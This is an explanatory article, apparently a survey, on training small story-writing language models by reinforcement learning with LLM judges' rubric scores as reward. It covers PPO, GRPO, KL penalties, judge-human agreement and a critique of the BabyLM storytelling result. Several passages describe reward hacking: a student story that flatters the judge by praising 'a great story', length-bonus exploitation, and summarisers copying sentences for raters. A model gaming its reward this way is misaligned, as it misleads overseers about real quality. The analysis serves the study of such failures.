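# LLM judges' scores as a training reward for small story-writing models

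## Background: small story models, LLM judges and rewards

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers can train a small language model, called the student, to write stories by having a larger one, called the judge, score them. The judge receives each story with a rubric, which lists criteria such as readability, coherence and creativity and describes what each score means. The researchers combine the judge's scores into a single number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the student to make high-scoring stories more likely. A judge whose scores train a student this way is called its teacher.

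The method is cheap because no person has to read the stories. Whether people would enjoy reading them is a separate question.

### Small models and why they write stories

A "small" language model has no fixed size limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines it as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Story-writing students range from OpenAI's GPT-2-small, with about 124 million parameters, to models with 7 to 9 billion, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the student in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026). The largest have more than sixty times as many parameters as the smallest, so a result for one size may not hold for another.

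Stories suit small models because even a very simple story requires grammar, some common sense and a memory of who did what, but almost no specialist knowledge. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) observed that models with about 125 million parameters rarely kept a text consistent beyond a few words. They suspected that the cause was the breadth of ordinary training text rather than the difficulty of English. So they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large set of short stories using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. To keep the stories varied, they required each one to include a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words.

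Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this material. In one of Eldan and Li's test openings, a girl named Jane tastes a friend's soup and makes a face. A 28-million-parameter model trained on the same material wrote that the soup was too bitter and that the friend offered bread and cheese instead. In the continuation by GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on general web text, the friend replies that soup "has to be fresh like your daughter".

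### How GPT-4's grades became a yardstick

Comparing such continuations by eye does not scale, and standard benchmarks require a fixed answer. Eldan and Li therefore had GPT-4 grade them like a school exercise. They wrote about 50 story openings, many of them cut off mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. They gave GPT-4 the opening and the completion and told it that a student had written the completion. GPT-4 wrote a general assessment, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. A model's score was the average over all its completions.

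| Model | Creativity | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 3.70 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| TinyStories model, 8 layers, width 64 | 4.68 | 6.14 | 4.45 |
| TinyStories model, 8 layers, width 128 | 5.97 | 7.23 | 7.10 |
| TinyStories model, 8 layers, width 768 | 7.02 | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-4 | 8.21 | 8.75 | 9.93 |

The consistency mark jumped when the model's width doubled from 64 to 128. The best small models nearly matched GPT-4 on grammar but stayed well behind it on creativity. However, GPT-4 was grading its own completions in the last row, and it had also helped write the small models' training stories. Some of their advantage over GPT-2-small may come from GPT-4 favoring stories that resemble its own, and the scores alone don't show how much.

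Grading one story at a time also hides repetition across stories. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of the TinyStories training set. To compare the variety of that set with their own, they had to show a judge four stories at once. They still used a version of Eldan and Li's grading to evaluate their own models, which had 1.25 to 35 million parameters. In a similar test published with *TF1-EN-3M* (2025), a collection of three million synthetic fables, three judges marked fables from ten models for grammar, creativity, clarity of the moral and adherence to the prompt, and their marks were averaged. By then judges' scores were a common way to report how well a small model writes. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, used them as a reward to train a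 student model the size of GPT-2-small.

### Reinforcement learning in one loop

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token in text they did not generate. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Every token in the text therefore provides a training signal.

In reinforcement learning, the student repeatedly writes stories from prompts, the judge scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make higher-scoring stories more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Each story gets a single score, which doesn't identify the sentences responsible for it, and the student is given no better example to copy. The student can therefore build only on what it already writes occasionally. Results from mathematics are consistent with this. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), reinforcement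 learning made the majority answer among many attempts right more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right.

The algorithms scale each change to the weights by the advantage, which is how much higher a story's reward is than the reward expected from the same student. Training makes a story that scores 6 more likely if the student usually gets 4, and less likely if it usually gets 8.

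Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robotics and games, limits the size of each step. For each token it maximises

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where the ratio is the token's probability under the updated student divided by its probability before the update. With ε at 0.2, a token from a good story earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as probable, and lowering a token from a bad story below 0.8 times its old probability brings no further gain either. The student has to write and be scored afresh before it moves on. The limit matters in practice: on seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for random behaviour and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

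PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the student, to predict the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The student writes several stories for the same prompt, and each one competes with the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four stories with rewards of 4, 5, 5 and 6 have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If all four had scored 5, every advantage would be 0 and the student would learn nothing from the group. GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO because each sample's advantage depends on the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

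Both methods usually include a leash, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote it as a deduction from the reward:

penalised reward = reward − β × log( probability under the student / probability under the starting model )

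If a story has become twenty times as probable as it was before training, the logarithm is about 3, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.3 off its reward. PPO implementations commonly subtract this penalty from the reward itself, while GRPO adds it to the training objective separately. Either way, the penalty keeps the student close to the fluent text it wrote before this training, and within the range of texts whose scores can still be trusted. It also limits how much reward the student can gain. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a 124-million-parameter model for positive sentiment, letting it move further from the original model brought higher rewards but less natural text.

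### Stories have no answer key

A story has no correct answer for a program to check it against, as a mathematics problem does, so a program cannot compute a true reward for it. Ziegler and colleagues faced this problem early, when they trained a model to continue excerpts from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. They paid people to pick the best of four continuations and trained a reward model, a network that learns from such choices to score new texts. With about 5,000 choices, they produced a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. But they wrote that the questions "do not have unambiguous ground truth", and even people who understood the task in the same way often chose differently.

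The reward for a story therefore has to be a measurable proxy for quality. A reward model is trained on readers' choices. A prompted judge relies on a rubric and whatever it learned about good writing in its own training, so its agreement with readers has to be checked separately. Mayer Martins and colleagues accordingly call their teacher's scores "a heuristic for story quality". Prompted judges are still attractive because they are convenient. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a judge that returned only 0 or 1 generally produced better student models than a trained reward model with continuous scores, and it was simpler to set up, although an adversarial procedure had first refined its instructions.

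Researchers check a proxy by comparing its scores with people's, mostly using two kinds of statistic. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If readers give four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9, the correlation is 1, although the two never give a story the same score. Chance-corrected agreement measures how often raters give the same verdict, adjusted for how often they would do so by guessing: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). Cohen's kappa is the best-known form. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled some of their own four-way comparisons, they picked the same option about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. The corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47.

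### Reporting a result and supplying a reward

Eldan and Li used an LLM judge to evaluate models, averaging its scores over about 500 completions per model. Random errors largely cancel in such an average, and a judge that overrates every story by one point still ranks the models correctly. The comparison therefore requires only system-level agreement, meaning that the judge and readers agree on which model writes better overall.

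During training, the judge must distinguish between several stories by the same student model, often written for the same prompt. These stories are much more alike than a story by GPT-2-small and one by GPT-4, so the judge has to be right about smaller differences. The relevant measure is within-model agreement, which can be poor even when the overall correlation is fairly high.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the apparent agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference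 ratings. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

Much of the loss came from tied scores. The judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it should have separated. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two answers was better, its choices achieved 61% of the possible improvement on a matched set of pairs, up from 21%. These were chat answers, mostly from different models or models given different instructions, and nobody trained on the scores, so the figures do not transfer to stories. The mechanism still applies to stories, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the differences between prompts, where the judge looked best.

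Training on a reward also changes the stories being scored. Suppose a judge gives half a point too much to any story that closes with a moral. The error cancels when we compare models that moralise equally often. In training, however, the moral earns a positive advantage whenever some stories in a group have one and the rest differ only in lacking it, so the student moralises more with every round. If this goes far enough, the reward keeps rising while quality falls, which is known as over-optimisation. Using human raters does not prevent this. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise articles, and these learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

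A more accurate judge does not necessarily produce a better student model. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. The judge gave each rubric criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better student in seven of eight comparisons. Accuracy was measured as agreement with a majority of three stronger models, without any human verdicts. Ratings most likely produced better students because they left fewer ties within a group, so more groups provided a training signal. The gains were small, between 0.005 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

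## A storytelling experiment with a very small student

Mayer Martins and colleagues tested whether a language model can learn from less text if it also gets feedback on what it writes. The idea came from children, who encounter between 100 million and a billion words by age 13, by the researchers' estimate, and get responses from the people around them. Large language models are trained on around ten trillion words, mostly without feedback. The researchers trained a small student model on about as much text as a child encounters, had it write hundreds of thousands of short stories, and used a larger model's grades as the reward.

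They entered the student in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to build the best language model from at most 100 million words of text. In 2025 the competition added an Interaction track, where a larger model could take part in training. The larger model could grade the student's text or write text for it, but participants could not give the student access to the larger model's weights or output probabilities (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*).

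### Six students and one opening

The student has the architecture of GPT-2-small, but the researchers trained it from scratch. They began with pretraining, which is ordinary next-word prediction, and made ten passes through 90 million words of text. More than half of this text was speech, such as film subtitles and conversations between parents and children. About a quarter came from books.

The researchers saved copies of the student during its initial training and later trained six of them by reinforcement learning. These copies had read 20, 50, 90, 200, 500 and 900 million words, counting repeats. The labels "20M student" to "900M student" give these word counts, not parameter counts. Each copy wrote 331,200 stories in 920 batches of 360, and PPO adjusted its weights as the scores came in.

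Every story continued the same opening, which mentions "a long, magical tale" and then begins "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". The student could add at most 90 tokens, or roughly 80 words. Using a single opening makes the stories easy to compare, but it is a narrow test of storytelling because it measures only how well the student continues one sentence.

### A teacher with instructions to be nice

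The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters and the largest of the three Llama models the competition rules allowed. Mayer Martins and colleagues chose it after pilot experiments because its scores were reasonably free of noise and agreed best with their own assessments of the stories. They also revised its instructions to discourage shortcuts and bring the scores closer to human judgment. They did not report the level of agreement, how many stories they compared or how many people took part. An informal check like this can rule out a very poor teacher, but it can't show how often the chosen one is right.

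The instructions begin: "You are a helpful teacher grading a student story. Be nice!" They tell the teacher to ignore the opening, mention a limit of about 80 words, and ask for three separate scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Readability | Narrative coherence | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Frequent and severe grammar errors; difficult to understand | No story: completely incoherent or too short | Dull or incomprehensible |
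| 1 | Noticeable grammar errors; mostly understandable | No logical flow, confusing narrative | Somewhat creative; mostly predictable |
| 2 | Few minor grammar errors; well-formed overall | Mostly coherent story and not cut off | Fairly creative and engaging |
| 3 | Correct grammar; well written | Coherent and logically structured story | Highly original, imaginative, and engaging |

The teacher must give three zeros to anything shorter than a full sentence. It replies with only three digits, whereas Eldan and Li had GPT-4 write an assessment before it gave marks. Short replies made it practical to grade the almost two million stories that the six students wrote in total.

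The researchers did not report what difference "Be nice!" made. If it raised every score by the same amount, it would have had no effect on training, because only the differences between stories' scores matter. It could have helped if it raised some of the weakest stories from 0 to 1 and left others at 0. It could also have hurt by giving middling stories the same score as good ones.

### Points and words in the reward

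The reward combines the teacher's scores with a bonus for length:

R = (1 / 1.4) × [ (sum of the three scores) / 9 + 0.4 × L / 100 ] + KL term

L is the number of words in the story, and the KL term penalizes moving away from the pretrained student. The factor 1 / 1.4 keeps the rest of the reward between 0 and 1.

One teacher point adds 1 / 9 / 1.4, or about 0.079, to the reward. One word adds 0.4 / 100 / 1.4, or about 0.0029, so a teacher point adds as much as about 28 words. The student can therefore gain as much by writing a longer story as by writing a slightly better one. For example, an 80-word story with scores of 0, 0 and 0 earns 0.23 before the KL term, the same as a 25-word story with 2 points out of 9.

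Mayer Martins and colleagues printed eight sample stories with their scores, lengths and rewards. For the 90M student and the 900M student, they chose the story with the highest reward and drew one at random from each third of the training run. The formula reproduces all eight printed rewards if the KL term is left out:

| Student | Story number | Readability, coherence, creativity (each 0–3) | Words | Reward by the formula | Printed reward |
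|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90M, best | 318,619 | 1, 2, 3 | 82 | 0.710 | 0.71 |
| 90M, random | 43,434 | 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 0.071 | 0.07 |
| 90M, random | 217,857 | 1, 1, 1 | 67 | 0.430 | 0.43 |
| 90M, random | 321,361 | 1, 2, 1 | 71 | 0.520 | 0.52 |
| 900M, best | 8,821 | 2, 3, 3 | 76 | 0.852 | 0.85 |
| 900M, random | 43,434 | 1, 2, 2 | 76 | 0.614 | 0.61 |
| 900M, random | 217,857 | 1, 0, 0 | 63 | 0.259 | 0.26 |
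| 900M, random | 321,361 | 1, 0, 0 | 67 | 0.271 | 0.27 |

Length counts for more than the weight of 0.4 suggests, because the teacher's scores were low. After training, the 90M student averaged 2.3 points out of 9, which adds 0.18 to the reward. The length bonus reaches 0.18 at 64 words. All three of the student's printed stories from the later part of the run are longer, so its typical late story probably earned more for length than for grades.

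However, a component's share of the total reward matters less to PPO than how much it differs between stories. Early in training, some stories stop after 25 words and others run to 80, so their length bonuses differ widely. Once most stories fill the 90 tokens, they get nearly the same bonus, and which ones PPO reinforces depends mainly on the grades.

### Longer stories and higher grades

All six students wrote longer stories after reinforcement learning, and students with more pretraining got better grades both before and after it. The 90M and 200M students improved most. The 900M student improved less but finished with the highest average grade. Its final stories were the shortest of the six, which Mayer Martins and colleagues interpret as a sign that it relied least on length.

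The 20M student learned to write long stories that still scored close to 0 out of 9, apart from a minor gain in creativity. When the teacher gives every story in a batch 0, their rewards under the formula differ only by the length bonus, so the student learns to write more. The researchers concluded that a student needs somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining before a teacher's grades can help it. That threshold is specific to this teacher and rubric. A scale with finer steps at the bottom might have given the 20M student's stories different scores, which it could have learned from.

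Readability improved less than the other two criteria, coherence and creativity. Even the 900M student rarely got 2 out of 3 for readability. Most of the progress came in the first 100,000 stories.

The KL divergence from the pretrained student rose early and then stayed at about 6, because the software automatically adjusts the weight of the penalty to hold the divergence steady. If that figure is the total for a whole story, as is usual in PPO software, a typical story from a trained student was about 400 times as probable as it had been before training. Spread over 80 or 90 tokens, that is a rise of 7 or 8% per token, so the students had stayed fairly close to where they started. The average entropy per word, which measures how unpredictable a student's word choices are, barely changed. This suggests that no student was repeating one successful story.

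### The 410 million words

The best-known result of the experiment is that one million words of interaction improved storytelling as much as 410 million further words of pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the student pretrained on 90 million words had an average score of 2.3, higher than the student pretrained on 500 million words had before reinforcement learning. The 410 million is the difference in pretraining between the two students.

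Mayer Martins and colleagues did not print the scale next to the 2.3, but it must be a total out of 9 for the three criteria, since their plots show averages of no more than about 1 out of 3 on each one. That is a low score. A story with noticeable grammar errors, no logical flow and a mostly predictable plot would get 1 on each criterion, or 3 in total. Both students in the comparison therefore wrote badly by the teacher's rubric.

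The larger problem is that the same teacher supplied the reward and measured the improvement. The 90M student had 331,200 attempts at raising the teacher's scores, while the 500M student was only learning to predict subtitles, conversations and books. The result shows that PPO can quickly raise a score it trains on. Finding out whether the stories improved by as much would require a held-out judge or human readers.

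The comparison also lacks two controls. One is a student trained on the length bonus alone and then graded by the teacher. Because the rubric lowers grades for stories that are too short, some of the gain may come from writing more. The other is a student that continues next-word prediction on actual stories. Eldan and Li's results suggest that a small model can learn a great deal from simple stories, so next-word prediction on 410 million words of mixed speech and prose may be a weak baseline.

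The count of one million words is also generous. It seems to cover only the teacher's scores, since three scores for each of 331,200 stories makes 993,600. Counting the 16-word opening each time would add 5.3 million words. During the same run, each student also wrote about 20 million words of its own and learned from them. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the competition now adds the text a student generates to the words it has seen. Under that rule, the ratio falls from about 410 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

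The advantage disappears when measured in computing time. Pretraining on 900 million words took two hours on four A100 graphics processors, or eight GPU-hours, so 410 million words would take less than four GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took 20 GPU-hours for each student. Mayer Martins and colleagues acknowledge that their method, though efficient in data, is "by no means computationally efficient". Someone with plenty of text could have reached the same grades in less computing time with more pretraining.

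### A small gain in entity tracking

The researchers also ran the BabyLM tests, which don't depend on the teacher's grades, on the 900M student before and after reinforcement learning. Most scores barely changed, so the training at least did little damage to the student's existing abilities. Accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one, went from 77.52% to 77.53%. The score on a test of world knowledge changed by 0.05 percentage points, and the average on a group of language-understanding tasks fell from 53.1% to 52.5%.

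The exception was entity tracking, which rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. In this test, a text describes people putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and the model has to give the correct contents of a box the highest probability among five options, so guessing would score 20%. Mayer Martins and colleagues suggest that the student improved because writing a coherent story also requires tracking characters and objects. That's plausible, and the gain can't be an artefact of the teacher's scoring preferences, because the student wasn't rewarded for its results on this test.

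But 2.8 points is a small difference on this test. The researchers trained with a single random seed, so they couldn't measure how much the score would vary between runs that differed only in the seed. In other work on models of similar size, scores have varied by more than that. In *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025), eight variants of one small model, which differed in settings such as vocabulary size, scored from 27.5% to 43.8%. *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026) includes a 58-million-parameter model whose score fell by 4.2 points when only the context length used in the test changed.

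A dialogue experiment from the same competition gives a more direct reason for caution. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, pretrained a 135-million-parameter model on conversations between children and their caregivers. They then used PPO to improve the child's side of the conversation, testing four rewards. One was a judge's score from 0 to 5 for how fitting and fluent a reply was. The other three measured how many words the small model's reply shared with a larger model's reply, how similar the two replies were in meaning, and how probable the small model's reply was under the larger model.

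Besides entity tracking, they tested whether the model preferred a child's real reply to a random one of the same length, which is much closer to what the training was meant to improve:

| Reward | Entity tracking (%) | Prefers the real reply (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 30.7 | 64.3 |
| Shared words | 16.2 | 62.0 |
| Similar meaning | 34.6 | 61.1 |
| Judge's score | 36.0 | 60.6 |
| Larger model's confidence | 34.1 | 63.7 |

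In training on short conversational replies, which contain no story, the judge's score produced the largest gain in entity tracking: 5.4 points, almost twice the 2.8 points gained in the storytelling experiment. It also produced the largest loss on the dialogue test. Since a reward for chatty replies can raise entity tracking this much without improving the replies, the 2.8-point gain is weak evidence of better narrative coherence.

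The judge's scores were also hard to train on. Padovani and colleagues chose OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the judge mainly because it reliably answered in the required format. It almost never gave a 0 or a 5. The average reward rose by only about half a point on the 0–5 scale, began to fall after about 3,000 steps, and then dropped so sharply that the researchers evaluated an early copy of the student model, saved at step 5,000. They had not searched extensively for good training settings, so the settings may have caused the failure, rather than the judge.

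The storytelling student won the 2025 Interaction track, but the win doesn't prove that the training reward helped. The student averaged 37.6 overall on the BabyLM tests, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' interactive baseline and 43.5 for the best baseline trained on text alone, which had a different architecture. No one reads a story as part of these tests. Gul and colleagues later noted that no entry in the Interaction track had outperformed the models in the main track, and they merged the two tracks.

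The headline claim about 410 million words is based on the 90M student, but the published before-and-after tests cover the 900M student. The only reported evidence that the 90M student improved is the teacher's score.

### What the highest-scoring stories look like

The 900M student's best story scored 8 out of 9: 2 for readability and 3 each for coherence and creativity. It has no characters or events. It tells its listener that "you have told us a great story that we cannot bear to believe", uses the word "story" five times in 76 words, and describes a story that "made a great deal of sense". It breaks off at "But it was all a mistake and wonder".

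Mayer Martins and colleagues call it a story about a story that appeals directly to the teacher's evaluation. The student probably hadn't learned to do this, because the story was number 8,821 of 331,200, from the 25th of 920 batches, when the student had barely changed. It looks like a lucky accident, and none of the 322,000 stories that followed earned a higher reward. It does reveal a weakness in the teacher, which gave full marks for coherence to a text that mentions a sensible story without telling one. Nobody has tested whether the words "great story" raised the score. A simple test would be to remove them and have the teacher grade the text again.

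The 90M student's best story came near the end of its run and is harder to explain as luck. It contains the sentence "She introduced her red coat into the eyes of his safety" and then a phrase about "a star light thunder escort". The teacher gave it 1 out of 3 for readability, but 2 for coherence and 3 for creativity. By the rubric, a 3 means a story is highly original and engaging, and a text that makes no sense should get 0. High creativity scores for strange word combinations are a particular risk with a student this weak, because it produces such combinations most easily.

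The scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. One random story by the 900M student, which introduces "an unquenchable king" who has to "stake his head on one native bird-cage", got 1 point out of 9. Many readers would probably still prefer it to a random text by the 90M student that got 3, a muddle of senators, captains and votes that never becomes a story.

The teacher's scoring also had a more systematic fault. The rubric requires that a story with a coherence score of 2 is not cut off. The student had to stop after 90 tokens, and seven of the eight printed stories break off in mid-sentence, yet the teacher gave four of those seven a 2 or 3 for coherence. The only story that ended on its own was the 25-word text that scored 0, 0 and 0. The length bonus, the other half of the reward, encourages the student to write until it hits the limit and its story is cut off. A teacher that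 applied the rubric strictly would therefore have worked against the bonus.

Eight stories are far too few to estimate how often the teacher goes wrong, and the two best ones are by definition extreme. Extreme cases still matter in reinforcement learning because the largest advantages change the student the most.

### Waiting for readers

Mayer Martins and colleagues did not study how the stories' content, vocabulary or sentence structure changed. They list the lack of validation as a limitation. They write that the teacher's rewards are only a heuristic, and that validating the approach on OpenMEVA, a benchmark for automatic measures of story quality, or with human annotations would strengthen it. They published all the students' stories, so anyone could mix early and late ones and ask readers which they prefer.

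No such study appears to have followed. Gul and colleagues cite the experiment in their 2026 call for papers, but as an example of how a teacher can supply numerical rewards. The claim that the stories improved still depends on the judgment of the teacher that trained the students.

*BabyStories*, an earlier BabyLM entry by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), based its reward on human preferences rather than a prompted judge. The researchers pretrained two student models, with 125 million and 774 million parameters, on about 100 million words. For each of 100 openings, two graduate students picked the best and the worst of four generated stories, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 500 pairs. The two annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.47 before they settled their differences by discussion. The researchers then used PPO to train both student models on the reward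 model's scores.

Afterwards a graduate student rated stories for 100 new openings on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Student | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency with opening | Plot coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, before PPO | 7.84 | 6.11 | 3.49 | 1.94 |
| 125 million parameters, after PPO | 6.82 | 5.66 | 3.37 | 1.89 |
| 774 million parameters, before PPO | 7.65 | 6.23 | 3.94 | 2.35 |
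| 774 million parameters, after PPO | 7.62 | 6.21 | 4.48 | 2.87 |

The larger student stayed closer to the opening and wrote somewhat more coherent plots, although the evidence for the improvement in plots was weak. The smaller student got worse, with clear losses in grammar and creativity, and tended to write long, repetitive stories. One story that begins with a visit to an aquarium repeats "We are going to be able to help each other" until the text ends.

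Zhao and colleagues had a single rater and only 500 pairs for training the reward model, so they could not tell whether the student was too small or the reward too poor. Mayer Martins and colleagues cite *BabyStories* in support of their finding that language models learn efficiently from reinforcement learning, but only the results for its larger student support that finding. The smaller student has the same architecture as the one Mayer Martins and colleagues used, and the person who read its stories preferred the ones it wrote before PPO.

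## How a rubric becomes a signal the student can learn from

Mayer Martins and colleagues added up three scores, but a rubric can become a reward in many other ways. Some researchers have trained the same student several times, changing only the reward, and found that the details of the reward matter a lot.

### Choosing the criteria

*Retell, Reward, Repeat* focuses first on whether a text is a story at all, rather than on qualities of a good story such as readability, coherence and creativity. The paper argues that no measure of quality suits every story, since a soothing bedtime story shouldn't be suspenseful. It therefore bases its rubric on the work of Tzvetan Todorov, a literary theorist who described plots as a sequence of five stages: a state of balance, a disruption, recognition of the disruption by a character or the narrator, an attempt to repair it, and a new balance.

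The number of stages determines a narrativity score from 1 to 5. A text without a disruption gets 1. Any other text gets one point plus one for each stage it contains, up to 5. Four stages are enough for full marks, so a story loses no points for opening in the middle of the action or ending on a cliffhanger.

The students in this study rewrite the endings of five-sentence stories after one event has changed. In one original story, Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates and they visit museums and go shopping. In the changed version, the plane crashes and kills everyone on board, and the student has to write a new ending. Three more criteria, each scored from 1 to 3, measure how well it does this:

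- **Logical:** nothing in the story contradicts anything else in it.
- **Rational:** every event has a causal or contextual connection to the rest.
- **Complete:** the new version keeps the key stages of the original.

One student, which had learned by imitating human-written endings, sent Kimmy to the museums anyway. Its story was complete, but neither logical nor rational.

### What three annotators agreed on

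To choose a judge, the researchers needed human scores for comparison. They selected 50 prompts and collected four endings for each, one written by a person and one each by Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They favored prompts for which the three models had written different endings. Three members of the team then scored all 200 stories without knowing the source of each one.

Annotators often read the same story differently. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money and looks around for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave it a 3 for logic. One of them reasoned that Evan might have forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still have his everyday cash. The third annotator gave it a 1, because a person without money can't afford anything.

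The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares how two raters rank the stories. The first row below averages each annotator's correlation with the median of the other two. Each of the other rows gives a judge's correlation with the median of all three annotators.

| Rater | Logical | Rational | Complete | Narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
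| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Selene 1 Mini 8B | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Gemini, a commercial model from Google, agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors Gemini, because the median of three people's scores is less noisy than the median of two. Prometheus and Selene, two open models built for grading, did worse, and Selene's scores for logic had no detectable relation to the annotators' scores.

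The annotators agreed on logic about 80% of the time. The researchers also reported two statistics that correct for chance agreement, which seem to contradict each other. Kappa was low, at 0.18, while Gwet's AC2 was high, at 0.76.

The two statistics define chance differently. The three annotators gave the top score for logic to 85.5%, 72% and 95.5% of the stories. If they had scored at random in those proportions, pairs of them would have agreed about 72% of the time on average. Kappa uses a baseline of this kind, so the observed 80% agreement is only a small improvement on chance. AC2 assumes that raters who are certain of a common verdict aren't guessing. The published figures imply that it sets chance agreement at only about 14%, which makes 80% a large improvement.

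AC2 is a reasonable measure of whether the annotators would mostly accept each other's scores. For a training reward, kappa is more useful as a warning, because the student learns only from stories whose scores differ. A judge that called every story logical would match these annotators 84% of the time on average, but the student would learn nothing about logic from it. Selene came close to this, giving the top score for logic to all 50 of Qwen's stories and all 50 of Olmo's. Such leniency can even raise AC2. When the researchers added one of the judges to the panel as a fourth rater, AC2 on logic rose to 0.81 while kappa fell to 0.12.

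### Scales and ties

Suppose a judge gives scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3 to four stories written for the same prompt. The mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so under GRPO the advantages are −0.58 for the first three stories and +1.73 for the last.

If all four stories get the same score, whether 2 or 3, the student learns nothing, even if a reader would find one of them much better than the rest.

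The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2.1 give the same advantages as scores of 2, 2, 2 and 3, which are −0.58 for each 2 and +1.73 for the highest score. A finer scale breaks ties that were hiding real differences, but it also turns tiny differences, including the judge's random errors, into full-sized training signals.

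A lone high score has more effect in a larger group. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, the student wrote 16 endings for each prompt. If one ending scores higher than the other 15, which tie, its advantage is 3.87. If that high score is a mistake, the student takes a large step in the wrong direction.

### Reasoning first, or the score alone

A judge can write out its reasoning before it gives a score, as GPT-4 did for Eldan and Li, or return the score alone. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* tried both and found that reasoning brought the judges' scores closer to the annotators'. It still left reasoning out of training, because the judge had to grade 16 endings per prompt and would have generated far too much text if it had explained every score.

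The prompt asks the judge to give a score and then explain it. Earlier work had suggested that asking for an explanation after an answer can make the answer more accurate. The software stops the judge as soon as the score appears, because writing the explanation would take more compute and couldn't change the score.

Cost was also the reason the researchers used one overall score for training. Scoring the three criteria separately takes three calls to the judge, so they replaced these with a single prompt that lists all three criteria and asks for one score. The overall score agreed slightly less well with the annotators, but it cost a third as much.

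### Adding scores up or taking the lowest

Separate scores have to be combined into a single reward. Mayer Martins and colleagues used a sum, which lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* instead uses the lowest of the three scores, on the grounds that a story that fails on any one criterion is undesirable, however well it does on the others.

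The two rules can lead training in opposite directions. Here are four invented stories for one prompt, with the advantages that GRPO would compute:

| Story | Logical, rational, complete | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Lowest | Advantage from the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | +1.18 | 1 | −0.58 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | +0.51 | 2 | +1.73 |
| C | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | −0.17 | 1 | −0.58 |
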